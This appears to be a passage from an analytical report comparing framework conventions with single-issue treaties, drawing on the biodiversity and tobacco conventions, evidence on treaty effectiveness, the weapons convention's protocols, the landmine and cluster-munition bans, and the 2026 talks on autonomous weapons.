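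The Nagoya Protocol covers genetic resources, such as a plant that a drug company wants to study. Users must get permission from the country that provides the resource and agree on terms for sharing the benefits. The parent convention already contained this principle, and the protocol mainly specifies how governments should enforce it. The protocol has fewer parties than the convention, and the United States, which has a large biotechnology industry, is not one of them.

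Neither protocol limits the clearing of forests or the draining of wetlands, which are among the main causes of species loss. The parties have relied on COP decisions to address these causes, setting targets that are not treaty obligations. In 2010 they adopted 20 global targets for 2020 and did not fully meet any of them. In 2022 they adopted a new set, including one to protect 30% of land and sea by 2030.

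The biodiversity convention failed in a different way from Kyoto. Its parties negotiated protocols and brought them into force, so in that sense the two-step procedure worked. They used it where importers and exporters, or providers and users, had something to trade, but left the expensive core of the convention as a vague duty.

### Tobacco: detail without protocols

The World Health Organization (WHO) adopted its Framework Convention on Tobacco Control in May 2003. It entered into force in February 2005, 90 days after the fortieth ratification, and had 181 parties by July 2020. According to *Global Implementation of Tobacco Demand Reduction Measures* (Hiilamo and Glantz, 2021), by the end of 2019 Argentina, Cuba, Haiti, Morocco, Switzerland and the United States had signed the convention but not ratified it, and Indonesia, one of the world's largest cigarette markets, had not signed it.

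The negotiators expected a series of protocols. *World Health Organization's Framework Convention for Tobacco Control* (Fidler, 2003) lists advertising, product regulation, illicit trade and liability as likely subjects. Only the protocol on illicit trade has been completed. *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* reports that the Conference of the Parties adopted it in 2012 and that it has been in force since 2018. It requires parties to license the tobacco supply chain and to trace packs through it. Well under half of the convention's parties have joined the protocol.

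Some of the remaining detail was in the parent convention from the start, which makes the treaty more of a hybrid than its name suggests. It requires health warnings to cover at least 30% of a pack's main display areas, recommends half, and gives parties three years to introduce them. Parties have five years to ban tobacco advertising, or to restrict it if their constitution protects commercial speech. The COP then adopted guidelines on taxes, smoke-free places, packaging and advertising, none of which needed ratification. In 2008, WHO added a package of recommended policies, with a scale for scoring each country.

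Guidelines were probably enough for these subjects because a government can ban smoking in bars without help from its neighbours. But a state that traces packs to stop smuggling needs other states to do the same and share what they find, so a binding mutual commitment is worth the trouble of ratification.

The convention was weak on taxes. Fidler points out that it recognises them as an important way to reduce smoking but requires parties only to report tax rates and consumption trends, not to raise taxes. Hiilamo and Glantz compared national policies before the convention with those of 2018 and 2019, taking most of the earlier data from the tobacco industry's internal records.

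| Policy | Countries with it, 1997–99 | Countries with it, 2018–19 |
|---|---|---|
| Picture warnings on packs | 0% | 58% |
| Ban on advertising at the point of sale | 12% | 51% |
| Smoking ban in indoor offices | 7% | 45% |
| Smoking ban in pubs | 0% | 40% |
| Ban on tobacco sponsorship | 11% | 30% |
| Taxes of at least 75% of the retail price | 13% | 20% |

They then tested whether countries that had been parties for longer were more likely to have each policy, after allowing for national income, the strength of the state and earlier policies. Each extra year since ratification raised the odds of picture warnings by 17% and of smoking bans in pubs or offices by 13%. Longer-standing parties were less likely to have high taxes, but this relationship was weak enough to be chance. The policies that spread were broadly those for which the convention or its guidelines set a standard and a deadline.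 This is decent evidence that the convention changed laws, although the countries that ratified early may have been the keenest to act.

### Did the tobacco convention reduce smoking?

The individual measures appear to reduce smoking. Gravely, Giovino and colleagues' *Implementation of key demand-reduction measures of the WHO Framework Convention* (2017) covers 126 countries and counts how many of five measures each had introduced at the highest level between 2007 and 2014: high taxes, smoke-free public places, large warnings, advertising bans and help with quitting. Average smoking prevalence fell from 24.7% in 2005 to 22.2% in 2015. Each additional measure was associated with a further fall of 1.57 percentage points, or 0.94 points after adjusting for region, income and membership of the convention.

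By 2014, only one country had all five measures at the highest level, and 51 had none. The number of countries at the highest level on taxes rose from 3 to 28, more progress than the weak tax article would suggest. The study focuses on the measures and provides little evidence about whether the treaty caused governments to adopt them. Only ten of the 126 countries were outside the convention, too few for a useful comparison.

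*Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* (Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues, 2019) tried to measure the effect of the treaty itself. It used data on cigarettes consumed per adult in 71 countries from 1970 to 2015, covering over 95% of world consumption. It applied two quasi-experimental designs, which estimate what would have happened without a policy when researchers cannot assign it at random.

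The first design was an interrupted time series. The researchers calculated how much consumption changed from each year to the next, fitted a trend to those changes up to 2003, and tested whether the trend's level or slope changed afterwards. Global consumption per adult had been falling since about 1985, and they found no statistically significant change in the pace of that decline after 2003.

The second design compared cigarette consumption with the predictions of a model fitted to the years before 2003. The model predicted each country's consumption from its economy, political system, tobacco industry and level of human development. By 2008, actual consumption was 150 cigarettes per adult per year above the prediction. That was within the 95% prediction interval, which extended to 364 above the prediction, so this design could not rule out a reduction either.

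The global average combined opposite results for richer and poorer countries. By 2013, adults in high-income countries were smoking over 1,000 fewer cigarettes a year than the model predicted, while adults in low- and middle-income countries were smoking over 500 more. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that tobacco companies may have moved their marketing to countries with weaker rules. If so, the convention could have shifted some smoking from rich countries to poor ones. The study cannot separate this possible effect from other causes, such as rising incomes, which would explain higher consumption in Asia, and the European Union's conditions for new members, which would explain part of the fall in Europe.

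Paraje, Flores Muñoz and colleagues (2024), in *Reductions in smoking due to ratification of the Framework Convention*, reached the opposite conclusion. They compared numbers of smokers, instead of cigarettes, in the ten years before and after ratification in 170 countries, excluding China. They estimate that there were 24 million fewer smokers under 25 than expected from earlier trends (uncertainty range 0.4 million to 47.6 million), and 2 million more people aged 45 to 59 who had quit. Relative to the earlier trend, smoking among the young fell about three times as fast in the 23 countries that also raised the tax share of the price by at least ten percentage points.

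Critics of the 2019 study by Hoffman and colleagues object that it dates the effect of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control from 2003, when only five countries ratified it, and that it uses trends going back to 1970. The objection to the long trends is fair. The objection to the start date is weaker than it looks, because Hoffman and colleagues found similar results when they started from the date the treaty became binding in each country, and from the start of negotiations in 1999. Hiilamo and Glantz also object that the study ignored the time between ratification and new laws. A study that ends in 2015 could easily miss effects that take a decade to build up.

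The 2024 study also has problems, because its data come from a global dataset in which statistical models fill the gaps between surveys and smooth the results. Hoffman and colleagues had rejected such data because smoothing can erase the sudden breaks that the method is meant to detect. Paraje and colleagues acknowledge the risk and report similar results for the 65 countries with the most surveys.

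Their result for low-income countries also depends heavily on how they project the earlier trend. Smoking prevalence among under-25s there was 8.7% before ratification, 8.6% in the year of ratification and 8.2% afterwards, yet the estimated effect after ten years is a fall in prevalence of about 37%. The projection must therefore have been rising steeply, even though actual prevalence had been flat. The model extends this curve ten years past its data, and such extrapolations can be badly wrong.

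The two studies disagree about whether the treaty helped and where. Hoffman and colleagues found the biggest improvement in high-income countries. Paraje and colleagues found that the decline in youth smoking slowed in those countries after ratification and was fastest in the poorest countries. Both could be partly right, because people can smoke fewer cigarettes without quitting, but the patterns differ so much that it is hard to trust either estimate of the treaty's own effect. Neither study had a proper control group, because nearly every country joined.

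The convention very probably helped to spread policies that reduce smoking, but it is still unknown how much smoking it prevented beyond what national governments would have prevented anyway. It may also have helped governments defend their laws. *The WHO FCTC's lessons* says the convention was of paramount importance when Uruguay successfully defended its tobacco rules before a tribunal. Neither statistical design would isolate that effect.

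As of 2026, the illicit trade protocol is still the convention's only protocol, and the United States is still not a party to either treaty. WHO aimed to cut smoking prevalence by 30% between 2010 and 2025. According to *Placing smoking prevalence in the context of tobacco control measures in Europe* (2025), only Africa and South-East Asia were on course to meet that target, and Europe was forecast to see a fall of 17%.

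### Do treaties in general achieve their aims?

Hoffman and another group of colleagues published a much broader review in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022. They searched 24,096 records, a figure Hoffman gives in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, and found 224 quantitative studies of treaties' effects. Only 82 reported their results in enough detail to combine statistically. The analysis covered 53 treaties, as Mathieu Poirier, one of the researchers, explains in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*

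Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* found that treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, while those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea and security had no measurable effect on average. In these five fields, enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions and expulsion from treaty bodies, were the only design choice associated with better results. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. This is a problem for framework conventions, which usually rely on reporting and review. The ozone protocol is an exception because it restricts trade with countries outside it.

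Treaties negotiated by larger groups also appeared to have less effect. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that consensus among many states weakens the text. A framework convention that aims for universal membership would be especially prone to this.

The review also found larger effects around the time of signature than at ratification, and none when a treaty entered into force. If that is right, the delays between adoption and entry into force may matter less than they seem to, because governments and companies respond to the negotiations. It would fit the Doha Amendment, whose legal force arrived too late to matter. But effects that appear later are also harder to detect, since more other things have changed by then, so I would not put much weight on

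 that finding alone.

This evidence does not isolate the effect of the framework form. *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, the published plan for the review, proposed comparisons by policy field, enforcement, number of member states and study design, but not between framework conventions and self-standing treaties. A new analysis of the same studies that made this comparison would also be hard to interpret. There are few framework conventions and most deal with the environment, so any difference could be due to the subject rather than the form.

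States also tend to choose a framework when they can't agree on details, so framework conventions cover more than their share of hard problems. *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements lessons from 20 years of INEA* describes a common distinction between "benign" problems, on which states want similar things, and "malign" ones, on which their interests conflict. Some researchers class ozone as benign for the European Union, which would help to explain the quick progress on ozone there. Climate change is much closer to the malign end. We therefore learn more about the problems of regulating chemicals and fossil fuels than about treaty design when we compare the ozone and climate treaties.

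Researchers disagree about what counts as success. Some ask whether a treaty solved the problem, and others ask whether it changed laws or behaviour. The tobacco convention does well when judged by new laws, but its effect on the number of cigarettes smoked is uncertain. The air pollution protocols look excellent when judged by emissions alone, but much less so when those emissions are compared with what would have happened anyway. A fair test of the framework form would need similar states to tackle the same problem under both a framework convention and a single-issue treaty.

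## What happened when weapons law tried both models?

Weapons law comes close to providing that test. The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a framework convention whose protocols restrict particular weapons. States that found its rules too weak have twice made a single-issue treaty outside it, on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and on cluster munitions in 2008. CCW members have also discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. In November 2026 they failed to agree to negotiate binding rules, so supporters of a ban may seek a separate treaty on these weapons too.

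### A parent convention with no weapons rules in it

The CCW's parent text deals with scope, entry into force, amendment and withdrawal, and leaves all bans and limits on weapons to the protocols. States adopted the first three protocols together with the convention. These cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, and incendiary weapons such as napalm. States added a protocol on blinding lasers in 1995 and one on explosive remnants of war in 2003.

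Article 4 of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons requires each new party to accept at least two protocols, because a state could otherwise join without accepting any limits. This minimum is easy to meet. Hardly any army had weapons that work by undetectable fragments, so a government that accepts the protocol banning them gives up almost nothing. The United States joined in 1995 with that protocol and the original mines protocol, and did not accept the protocols on incendiary weapons, lasers and explosive remnants until 2009. Still, the ozone and climate conventions have no such minimum.

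Each protocol enters into force six months after 20 states have consented to it. The laser protocol, the amended mines protocol and the explosive remnants protocol each took between two and a half and three years to enter into force, less time than most of the environmental protocols took.

Under Article 8 of the CCW, states adopt new protocols "in the same manner as this Convention", which the 1980 conference adopted by consensus. The parties have decided by consensus ever since, even on whether to start negotiating. Any of the 128 parties can therefore block a protocol, even though it would be free not to join. The ozone convention, by contrast, lets its parties vote if consensus fails.

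### Blinding lasers: an early success

In the early 1990s several armies were developing lasers that could permanently blind soldiers from a distance, and a Chinese company was offering one for export. Sweden and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, pressed for a ban. The United States resisted until September 1995, when the Pentagon changed its policy. In October the CCW's first review conference adopted a protocol that bans the use and transfer of lasers designed to cause permanent blindness.

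About 110 states, including the United States, Russia and China, have accepted the protocol on blinding laser weapons, and no army is known to have used such weapons widely. The framework convention helped because its parties already had a conference scheduled and a standard form for new rules.

But governments gave up little by accepting the ban. Armies did not yet depend on these weapons, and few generals wanted them. The definition is also narrow. It leaves out range finders that might blind someone by accident, and lasers aimed at cameras and gun sights, so armies could keep the lasers they did want. The protocol shows that consensus can produce a ban that includes the military powers when they have little to lose.

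### Mines and cluster munitions under both models

The same review conference could not agree on mines in 1995, but it adopted an amended mines protocol in May 1996. The protocol requires anti-personnel mines to be detectable. Armies must also fence, mark and guard their minefields, or use mines that destroy or deactivate themselves. Governments could put off some of these requirements for nine years.

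Many governments wanted a total ban on antipersonnel landmines. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited them to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign one. They negotiated the text in Oslo under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority. The United States asked for exceptions, notably for Korea, and did not join the treaty when it failed to get them.

Cluster munitions, which scatter small bomblets over a wide area, followed a similar path. In November 2006 the CCW parties could not agree to negotiate a ban, so Norway opened separate talks in February 2007. In May 2008, 107 states meeting in Dublin adopted a convention, which was signed in Oslo that December. The CCW parties kept working on a weaker protocol until 2011.

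| Treaty | Adopted | In force | Main rule | Parties | Major powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCW amended mines protocol | May 1996 | Dec 1998 | Mines must be detectable, and either fenced and guarded or self-destructing | Just over 100 | Includes the US, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel |
| Ottawa mine ban | Sep 1997 | Mar 1999 | No use, production, stockpiling or transfer | About 160 | All six stayed out |
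| CCW draft cluster protocol | Rejected Nov 2011 | – | Ban on cluster munitions made before 1980, looser limits on newer ones | – | The US and several other large holders supported it |
| Oslo cluster munitions ban | May 2008 | Aug 2010 | No use, production, stockpiling or transfer | About 110 | All six stayed out |

The mine ban is stricter than the CCW protocol on mines but has about 50 more parties. Most governments had no great need of anti-personnel mines, and a clear ban backed by a large public campaign was easy to join. The CCW protocol does, however, include the armies with the biggest stocks. The single-issue treaties also took effect sooner after adoption, even though they needed more ratifications. The mine ban needed 40 and took about 18 months, and the cluster munitions ban needed 30 and took 26 months. A CCW protocol needs only 20 ratifications.

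Parties to the mine ban have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. Recorded casualties from mines and other explosive remnants fell from over 9,000 in 1999 to under 4,000 in 2013, then rose again with the wars in Syria, Yemen, Ukraine and Myanmar. Some of the early fall came from the end of older wars and from funding for clearance, so it wasn't all due to the ban. The ban's influence on countries that haven't joined is also limited. The United States stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in 1992, but it sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023 and mines in 2024.

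In the 2011 negotiations, supporters of a ban used the consensus rule against the military powers. About 50 states, most of them members of the Oslo convention, refused to accept the draft protocol on cluster munitions because it would have given legal approval to weapons they had just banned. The American delegation replied that the draft would have immediately prohibited more than two million American cluster munitions, and that states outside the Oslo convention held 85 to 90% of the world's stocks. I find this a hard case because prohibiting those two million weapons would have been a real gain, but the draft also had long transition periods and might have made the newer weapons respectable again.

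The comparison is imperfect because the CCW helped bring about the treaties that competed with it. Governments that wanted a mine ban identified one another as allies at its meetings in 1996, and its failure to agree a ban was their best argument for negotiating elsewhere. Without a framework convention, they might have organised later or not at all.

### The members that left

Both bans have recently lost members. Lithuania's withdrawal from the cluster munitions convention took effect in March 2025. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the mine ban in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February 2026. All five border Russia, which never joined either treaty. They argued that they could not give up weapons that Russia was using in Ukraine.

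A state at war cannot complete a withdrawal from the mine ban treaty until the fighting ends. Ukraine therefore told the United Nations in 2025 that it was suspending the treaty's operation, although the treaty has no provision for suspension.

Only five of the 166 members left, but they were among those with the most reason to want mines. A ban that mainly attracts states with no use for the weapon will look stronger in peacetime than it is.

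The five states that left the mine ban are still bound by the framework's weaker rules. As parties to the CCW's amended mines protocol, they must make their mines detectable and mark their minefields. Armies might not follow these rules in a major war, however. Russia is also a party, and it has laid vast minefields in Ukraine, some by methods that appear to violate the protocol.

### Twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons

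An autonomous weapon can find, choose and attack a target without a person intervening. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, CCW parties held informal expert meetings on such weapons from 2014 to 2016, then set up a formal group of governmental experts, which has met every year since.

The group's instructions changed slowly. In 2021 the parties asked it to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). In 2023 they asked for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025), which left open whether the instrument would be a treaty. The group meets for ten days a year, according to *CCW Report Vol. 11 No. 4*, published by the disarmament campaigners Reaching Critical Will. The parties' own annual meeting in 2025 lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate (Reaching Critical Will, *CCW Report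 Vol. 13 No. 5*).

The experts did make some progress. They provisionally agreed on a working description of an autonomous weapon, which appears in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) with the warning that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". A United Nations transcript records that the group had reached consensus on a full set of elements by the 2026 review conference. Delegates therefore had a draft to work from, although Magnus Løvold, who writes for the pro-treaty advocacy group Lex International, describes the final report as heavily watered down.

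Between 2023 and 2026, the United States went from supporting UN resolutions on autonomous weapons to opposing them. In 2023, the General Assembly's disarmament committee passed a resolution by 164 votes to 5, with Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia against, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023). In December 2024, only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against a similar resolution in the full Assembly, the United Nations reported. On 29 October 2026, the committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW to move to negotiations. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, lists the five opponents as the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea. The 2026 resolution called for more than the earlier ones, which may explain part of the American shift.

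UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for launching negotiations. In August he and the head of the ICRC called the November conference "the clearest path available" to binding rules, according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*. Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol within a year. Peru's ambassador Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested two years, with 15 days of talks in each.

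### The review conference of November 2026

Russia held up the agenda on the first day. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal then shrank, and the table is based on that account.

| Stage | What the experts would do | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Draft of 23 October | Negotiate | A draft protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon, 20 November | Negotiate | A "framework protocol" |
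| Friday night | Negotiate | A protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate by consensus | An instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, from about 3:30 | Elaborate by consensus | An instrument |

The "framework protocol" puzzled the delegates because the CCW is already a framework convention. The difficulty lay in the second step, negotiating protocols under the convention, and the proposal would have added a third step after it.

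Løvold writes that Russia objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and that its delegation reportedly had no instructions to accept any negotiations. Løvold is a committed supporter of a treaty, but news agencies confirm the outcome. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), reported that the parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) adds that the parties will draft the text before deciding whether to make it a binding protocol.

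The United States and Russia both opposed a treaty mandate. JURIST reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that the laws of war already cover these weapons. Israel had voted against the resolution in October, but reports of the conference do not describe it as playing a leading role.

Estimates of the majority's size vary a little. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count midway through the week. According to JURIST, those 98 include states that were only open to negotiating. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) cites the Guardian's figure of more than 100 states seeking a new law.

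The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result a significant step forward in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted that the parties had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. The result is a small advance on earlier mandates, which required the experts to produce "possible measures" in 2021 and "elements of an instrument" in 2023. They must now produce the instrument itself. At that rate, I don't expect a binding protocol in 2028.

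### Framework, consensus rule or military interests?

The framework form explains the least. A CCW protocol binds only the states that accept it, so the majority could have adopted one and left Russia and the United States outside. Only the consensus rule prevented this. With 98 supporters among the CCW's 128 parties, a vote under the ozone convention's three-quarters rule would have been close, though a two-thirds rule would have been enough. (Some of the 98 may not be CCW parties, which would lower the share.)

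A single-issue negotiation under a strict consensus rule could have stalled in the same way. The bans on landmines and cluster munitions avoided this because their organisers invited governments that already wanted a ban and did not give the others a veto.

Some countries wanted to use their veto to protect their military interests. The blinding laser protocol was adopted under the same framework and the same consensus practice, but autonomous weapons are much more useful to armies than blinding lasers were. For example, a drone that can pick its own target keeps working when an enemy jams its radio link. Activists told the Associated Press that armed forces had already used such drones in some places, though not yet widely. An early ban would therefore require the leading military powers to give up much more than the laser ban did.

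The consensus rule best explains why there is no mandate for a treaty, and military interests best explain why some of the most important states would stay out of any treaty. Changing the rule would fix only the first problem and might make the second worse, because the veto it gives them is one reason Russia and the United States take part in the CCW.

The framework is partly to blame for the delay. It gave governments an obvious place to send the issue, and each new mandate gave them a reason to wait for the next review conference. Its last protocol, from 2003, deals mainly with clearing up after a war. The parties have not adopted new limits on a type of weapon since the amended mines protocol of 1996. A permanent institution makes it easier to start talks, but it can also keep a majority talking for years after agreement has become unlikely.

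### What would a separate treaty gain and lose?

Supporters of a separate treaty could ask the General Assembly to open negotiations by majority vote, as it did for the 2017 nuclear weapons ban, or one government could invite the others, as Canada and Norway did. Either route would be faster. The mine ban took 14 months from Axworthy's invitation to signature, and the cluster munitions ban took about 15 months from the first Oslo meeting to an agreed text, while the CCW's experts have two years to write a document that may not bind anyone. A separate treaty could also include outright prohibitions that Russia and the United States would probably remove from any CCW text, such as a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

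The October vote overstates the support for leaving the CCW. The resolution asked the CCW to negotiate, and a government can vote for that without wanting a treaty that Russia and the United States would reject. The count of 98 states is a better measure, though it includes some that specifically wanted a CCW protocol.

The United States and Russia would almost certainly stay out of a separate treaty on autonomous weapons. Their absence would weaken it more than it weakened the mine ban, because autonomous weapons may matter much more in a war between major armies. The states on Russia's border have just left the mine ban because Russia was outside it, and they would have the same reason to avoid a ban on autonomous weapons. A single-issue treaty can include the military powers, as the 1993 chemical weapons ban does, but only if they are willing to give up the weapon.

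Stigma might also work less well against autonomous weapons than against mines. Inspectors can count and destroy mines, but autonomy can be a software setting on a drone that also flies under human control. Outsiders may be unable to tell which mode a soldier used. A treaty would need rules on records and testing, and states outside it would not have to follow them.

Governments could negotiate a separate treaty while the CCW's experts continue until 2028, using the elements already agreed there as a first draft. Governments negotiated on cluster munitions both inside and outside the CCW between 2007 and 2011. But once supporters of a ban had their own treaty, they would not accept a weaker CCW protocol for everyone else. If the same happened with autonomous weapons, a successful separate treaty could end the chance of even modest rules that bind Russia and the United States.

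## What does each model gain and give up?

Supporters of rules on autonomous weapons can seek a strict treaty without Russia and the United States, or a weaker one that might include them. Other treaty-makers face milder versions of this choice, since framework conventions tend to attract more members but require less of them than single-issue treaties do. The two models also differ in how they handle new knowledge, where later negotiations take place, how the rules change, and how compliance is checked.

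### Participation against depth

A high rate of compliance may only show that treaties require little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) make this argument in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, using a measure they call depth, which is how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done anyway. Other scholars had observed that states keep most of their treaty commitments with little threat of punishment, and concluded that treaties can manage without much enforcement. Downs and colleagues imagine a school board member who finds that the orchestras in her district play as few wrong notes as those in the next district, despite 75% fewer rehearsals. Her orchestras may have switched to easier music, and governments likewise pick treaties they expect to keep.

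They also modelled two countries that each start with tariffs of 100%. Both gain if both cut, but each gains more if it cheats while the other complies. Only the threat of renewed tariffs keeps them to the deal. A 5% cut needs a threat of two periods of retaliation, and even a threat to retaliate forever can support a cut of only about 37%. The exact figures depend on the assumptions, but more generally, as a treaty gets deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits, so the treaty needs stronger enforcement.

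One way to get a deep treaty is therefore to admit only states that will rarely want to break it. In 1996 Downs and colleagues said they did not know whether states have to choose between depth and size. They went further in 1998 with a model in which members vote on one limit for everybody. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, illustrates this model with eleven states ranked from cleanest to dirtiest. If all eleven join and decide by simple majority, they adopt the sixth state's preferred limit. If the five cleanest start alone, they adopt the much stricter limit that the third state prefers, and can admit other states when those states are willing to accept it.

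A framework convention takes the opposite approach, starting broad and deepening later. Its supporters expect regular meetings and shared data to change what governments will accept, a view that Downs, Danish and Barsoom criticised in 2000. One danger is that reluctant states take part in every later decision. For example, the Mediterranean countries signed a framework convention against marine pollution in Barcelona in 1976. Downs and colleagues count the wider plan behind it as a failure because its members reached consensus by dropping any meaningful restrictions on dumping.

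The ozone treaties did deepen, however, and later agreements might plausibly be easier than first ones. Chacha and Nussipov argue in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements* that large groups make shallow first agreements because their members want different things, but they expect this effect to be absent from follow-up agreements. Their argument concerns trade agreements, whose members can deny outsiders the benefits. Nobody can deny outsiders the benefits of a cleaner sea, so the argument may not apply to pollution.

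Gilligan doubts that the trade-off is general. It follows from the assumption that every member must accept the same limit, and many treaties don't require this. In Gilligan's model, five states bargain over pollution and can accept different limits. The table gives each state's emissions.

| | No treaty | Treaty without the heavy polluter | Treaty with all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| State that proposes the treaty | 1 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
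| Each of three other light polluters | 1 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Heavy polluter | 2 | 2 | 1.34 |
| Total | 6 | 3.47 | 2.18 |

Including the heavy polluter in the treaty leads to deeper emissions cuts. The polluter cuts its own emissions by only a third, but the others benefit so much from this that three of them agree to cut theirs by 89% instead of 67%.

The heavy polluter would still prefer to stay out and benefit from the others' cuts without making its own. It joins only because, in the model, a refusal by any invited state blocks the treaty. Gilligan admits this is a limitation, since real treaties usually enter into force even if some states refuse. The model therefore shows that a broad treaty can be deep, but not how to get reluctant states to join.

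Castro (2013), in *Regime design and cooperation*, notes that many environmental agreements set different rules for different groups of countries. Britain's record on sulphur also fits Gilligan's argument, because Britain accepted a deep cut once each country had its own limit. But a total ban on a weapon is the same for everyone, so the trade-off is harder to avoid there. A single-issue treaty can also give its members different duties, so Gilligan's reply supports flexible obligations more than framework conventions.

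The number of members can also be a poor measure of participation. Gilligan writes that the Montreal Protocol entered into force with only 29 states and the European Community, but that they accounted for 82% of the world's consumption of chlorofluorocarbons.

### Waiting for better knowledge

Governments that write detailed rules early may regulate the wrong thing. Villalobos and Maas point to the Collingridge dilemma, in which a new technology is easiest to control before people understand its effects and hard to change by the time they do. As a compromise, a framework convention lets states set up institutions early and write the detailed rules once they know more. Villalobos and Maas add that a treaty based on rushed compromises could keep poor rules in place for decades.

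Waiting is worthwhile only if the knowledge arrives, governments then act on it, and the damage in the meantime is tolerable. Vague duties can help during the wait because they usually set a minimum and leave ambitious governments free to do more. But Villalobos and Maas warn that other governments may treat the minimum as all they need to do.

Thompson (2010), in *Rational design in motion*, examined whether uncertainty explains the flexible parts of the climate treaties. Because nearly every issue involves some uncertainty and nearly every treaty has some flexibility, finding both together proves little. Thompson therefore looked at what governments argued for during the negotiations and tested two rival explanations: that powerful states got the terms they wanted, or that states facing high costs pushed for ways to reduce them.

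Uncertainty explained the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 well, but Thompson found that later changes had more to do with self-interest and bargaining power. For example, in 2001 Russia almost doubled the credit it could claim for carbon absorbed by its managed forests, when the protocol could not enter into force without Russia. A government can describe its reluctance to pay as a need for more research, and other states will find it hard to tell the difference. This is easier to do when a framework sets no date for the next protocol.

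Detailed treaties can also be designed to cope with uncertainty. Thompson distinguishes between uncertainty that affects all states and uncertainty that affects some more than others. If new science could change the problem for all states, the parties need a way to revise the rules for everyone. If one country's economy might collapse, an escape clause for that country is enough. States can also fix a target and leave each government to choose how to meet it, as they did in the Montreal Protocol, which set one limit for five chemicals combined. The case for a framework is therefore strongest when states don't yet know what to regulate. If they only disagree about how much to regulate, a detailed treaty with adjustable limits may work just as well.

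### A permanent forum

A framework convention commits its members to negotiating future rules with one another. Meyer (2014), in *Collective Decision Making in International Governance*, compares such bodies to legislatures whose members are states. Governments that create one give up some of their freedom to choose different negotiating partners for each issue. In return, each knows it can take part in negotiating the next rule. This is especially valuable for small states, because larger ones could otherwise agree among themselves and present them with the result.

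Villalobos and Maas report that Matz-Lück is less hopeful. States choose a framework because they are already deadlocked on the substance, which suggests that any protocol with specific duties will also be slow and difficult. How slow probably depends on the cause of the deadlock, because a forum is much more useful when governments lack information than when they want incompatible things. In 1985 governments disagreed about ozone partly because the evidence was thin, and new measurements soon changed that. But Russia still does not accept a treaty on autonomous weapons after twelve years of meetings.

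Governments can also break this commitment more easily than Meyer's argument implies. Canada and Norway remained in the CCW but led separate negotiations on mines and cluster munitions, and a right to take part in a convention's talks is of little use if the other members negotiate elsewhere. The United States has announced that it will leave the climate convention altogether.

### One set of institutions or several

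International lawyers call the growth of specialised fields of law "fragmentation", which Peters (2017), in *The refinement of international law*, dates mainly to the years after 1989. Separate treaties on related problems add to fragmentation and can create a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions with no hierarchy among them. States may then have contradictory duties, and powerful governments can take an issue to whichever body favours them, a practice called forum shopping.

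Forum shopping sometimes produces stronger rules. The UN already had an agency for intellectual property, but the countries that generate most patents moved the subject to the World Trade Organization. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal explain in *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001) that the trade body had better means of enforcement. Poorer countries that wanted to stay in the trade system had to accept the patent rules too. Whether this was an improvement for a country depends largely on whether it sells or buys patented goods.

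A framework convention can reduce fragmentation by giving related agreements a common objective, secretariat and membership. It also makes bargains across issues easier, so a government might accept limits on one activity in return for technical help with another.

But a framework can also fragment from within. Villalobos and Maas note the risk that states will ratify different protocols with different reservations, so that members of the same regime owe each other different duties. This happened to the ozone treaties as their amendments accumulated. Covering many subjects in one framework also lets a dispute about one of them hold up the rest. If states have made separate treaties, the others can stay in force when one collapses.

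### Changing the rules later

Villalobos and Maas, citing Brian Israel's article *Treaty Stasis* (2014), list the difficulty of amending large treaties as an argument for frameworks. The Basel Convention's export ban, for example, took more than two decades to enter into force. A framework convention is designed to accommodate change, although its protocols also need ratification.

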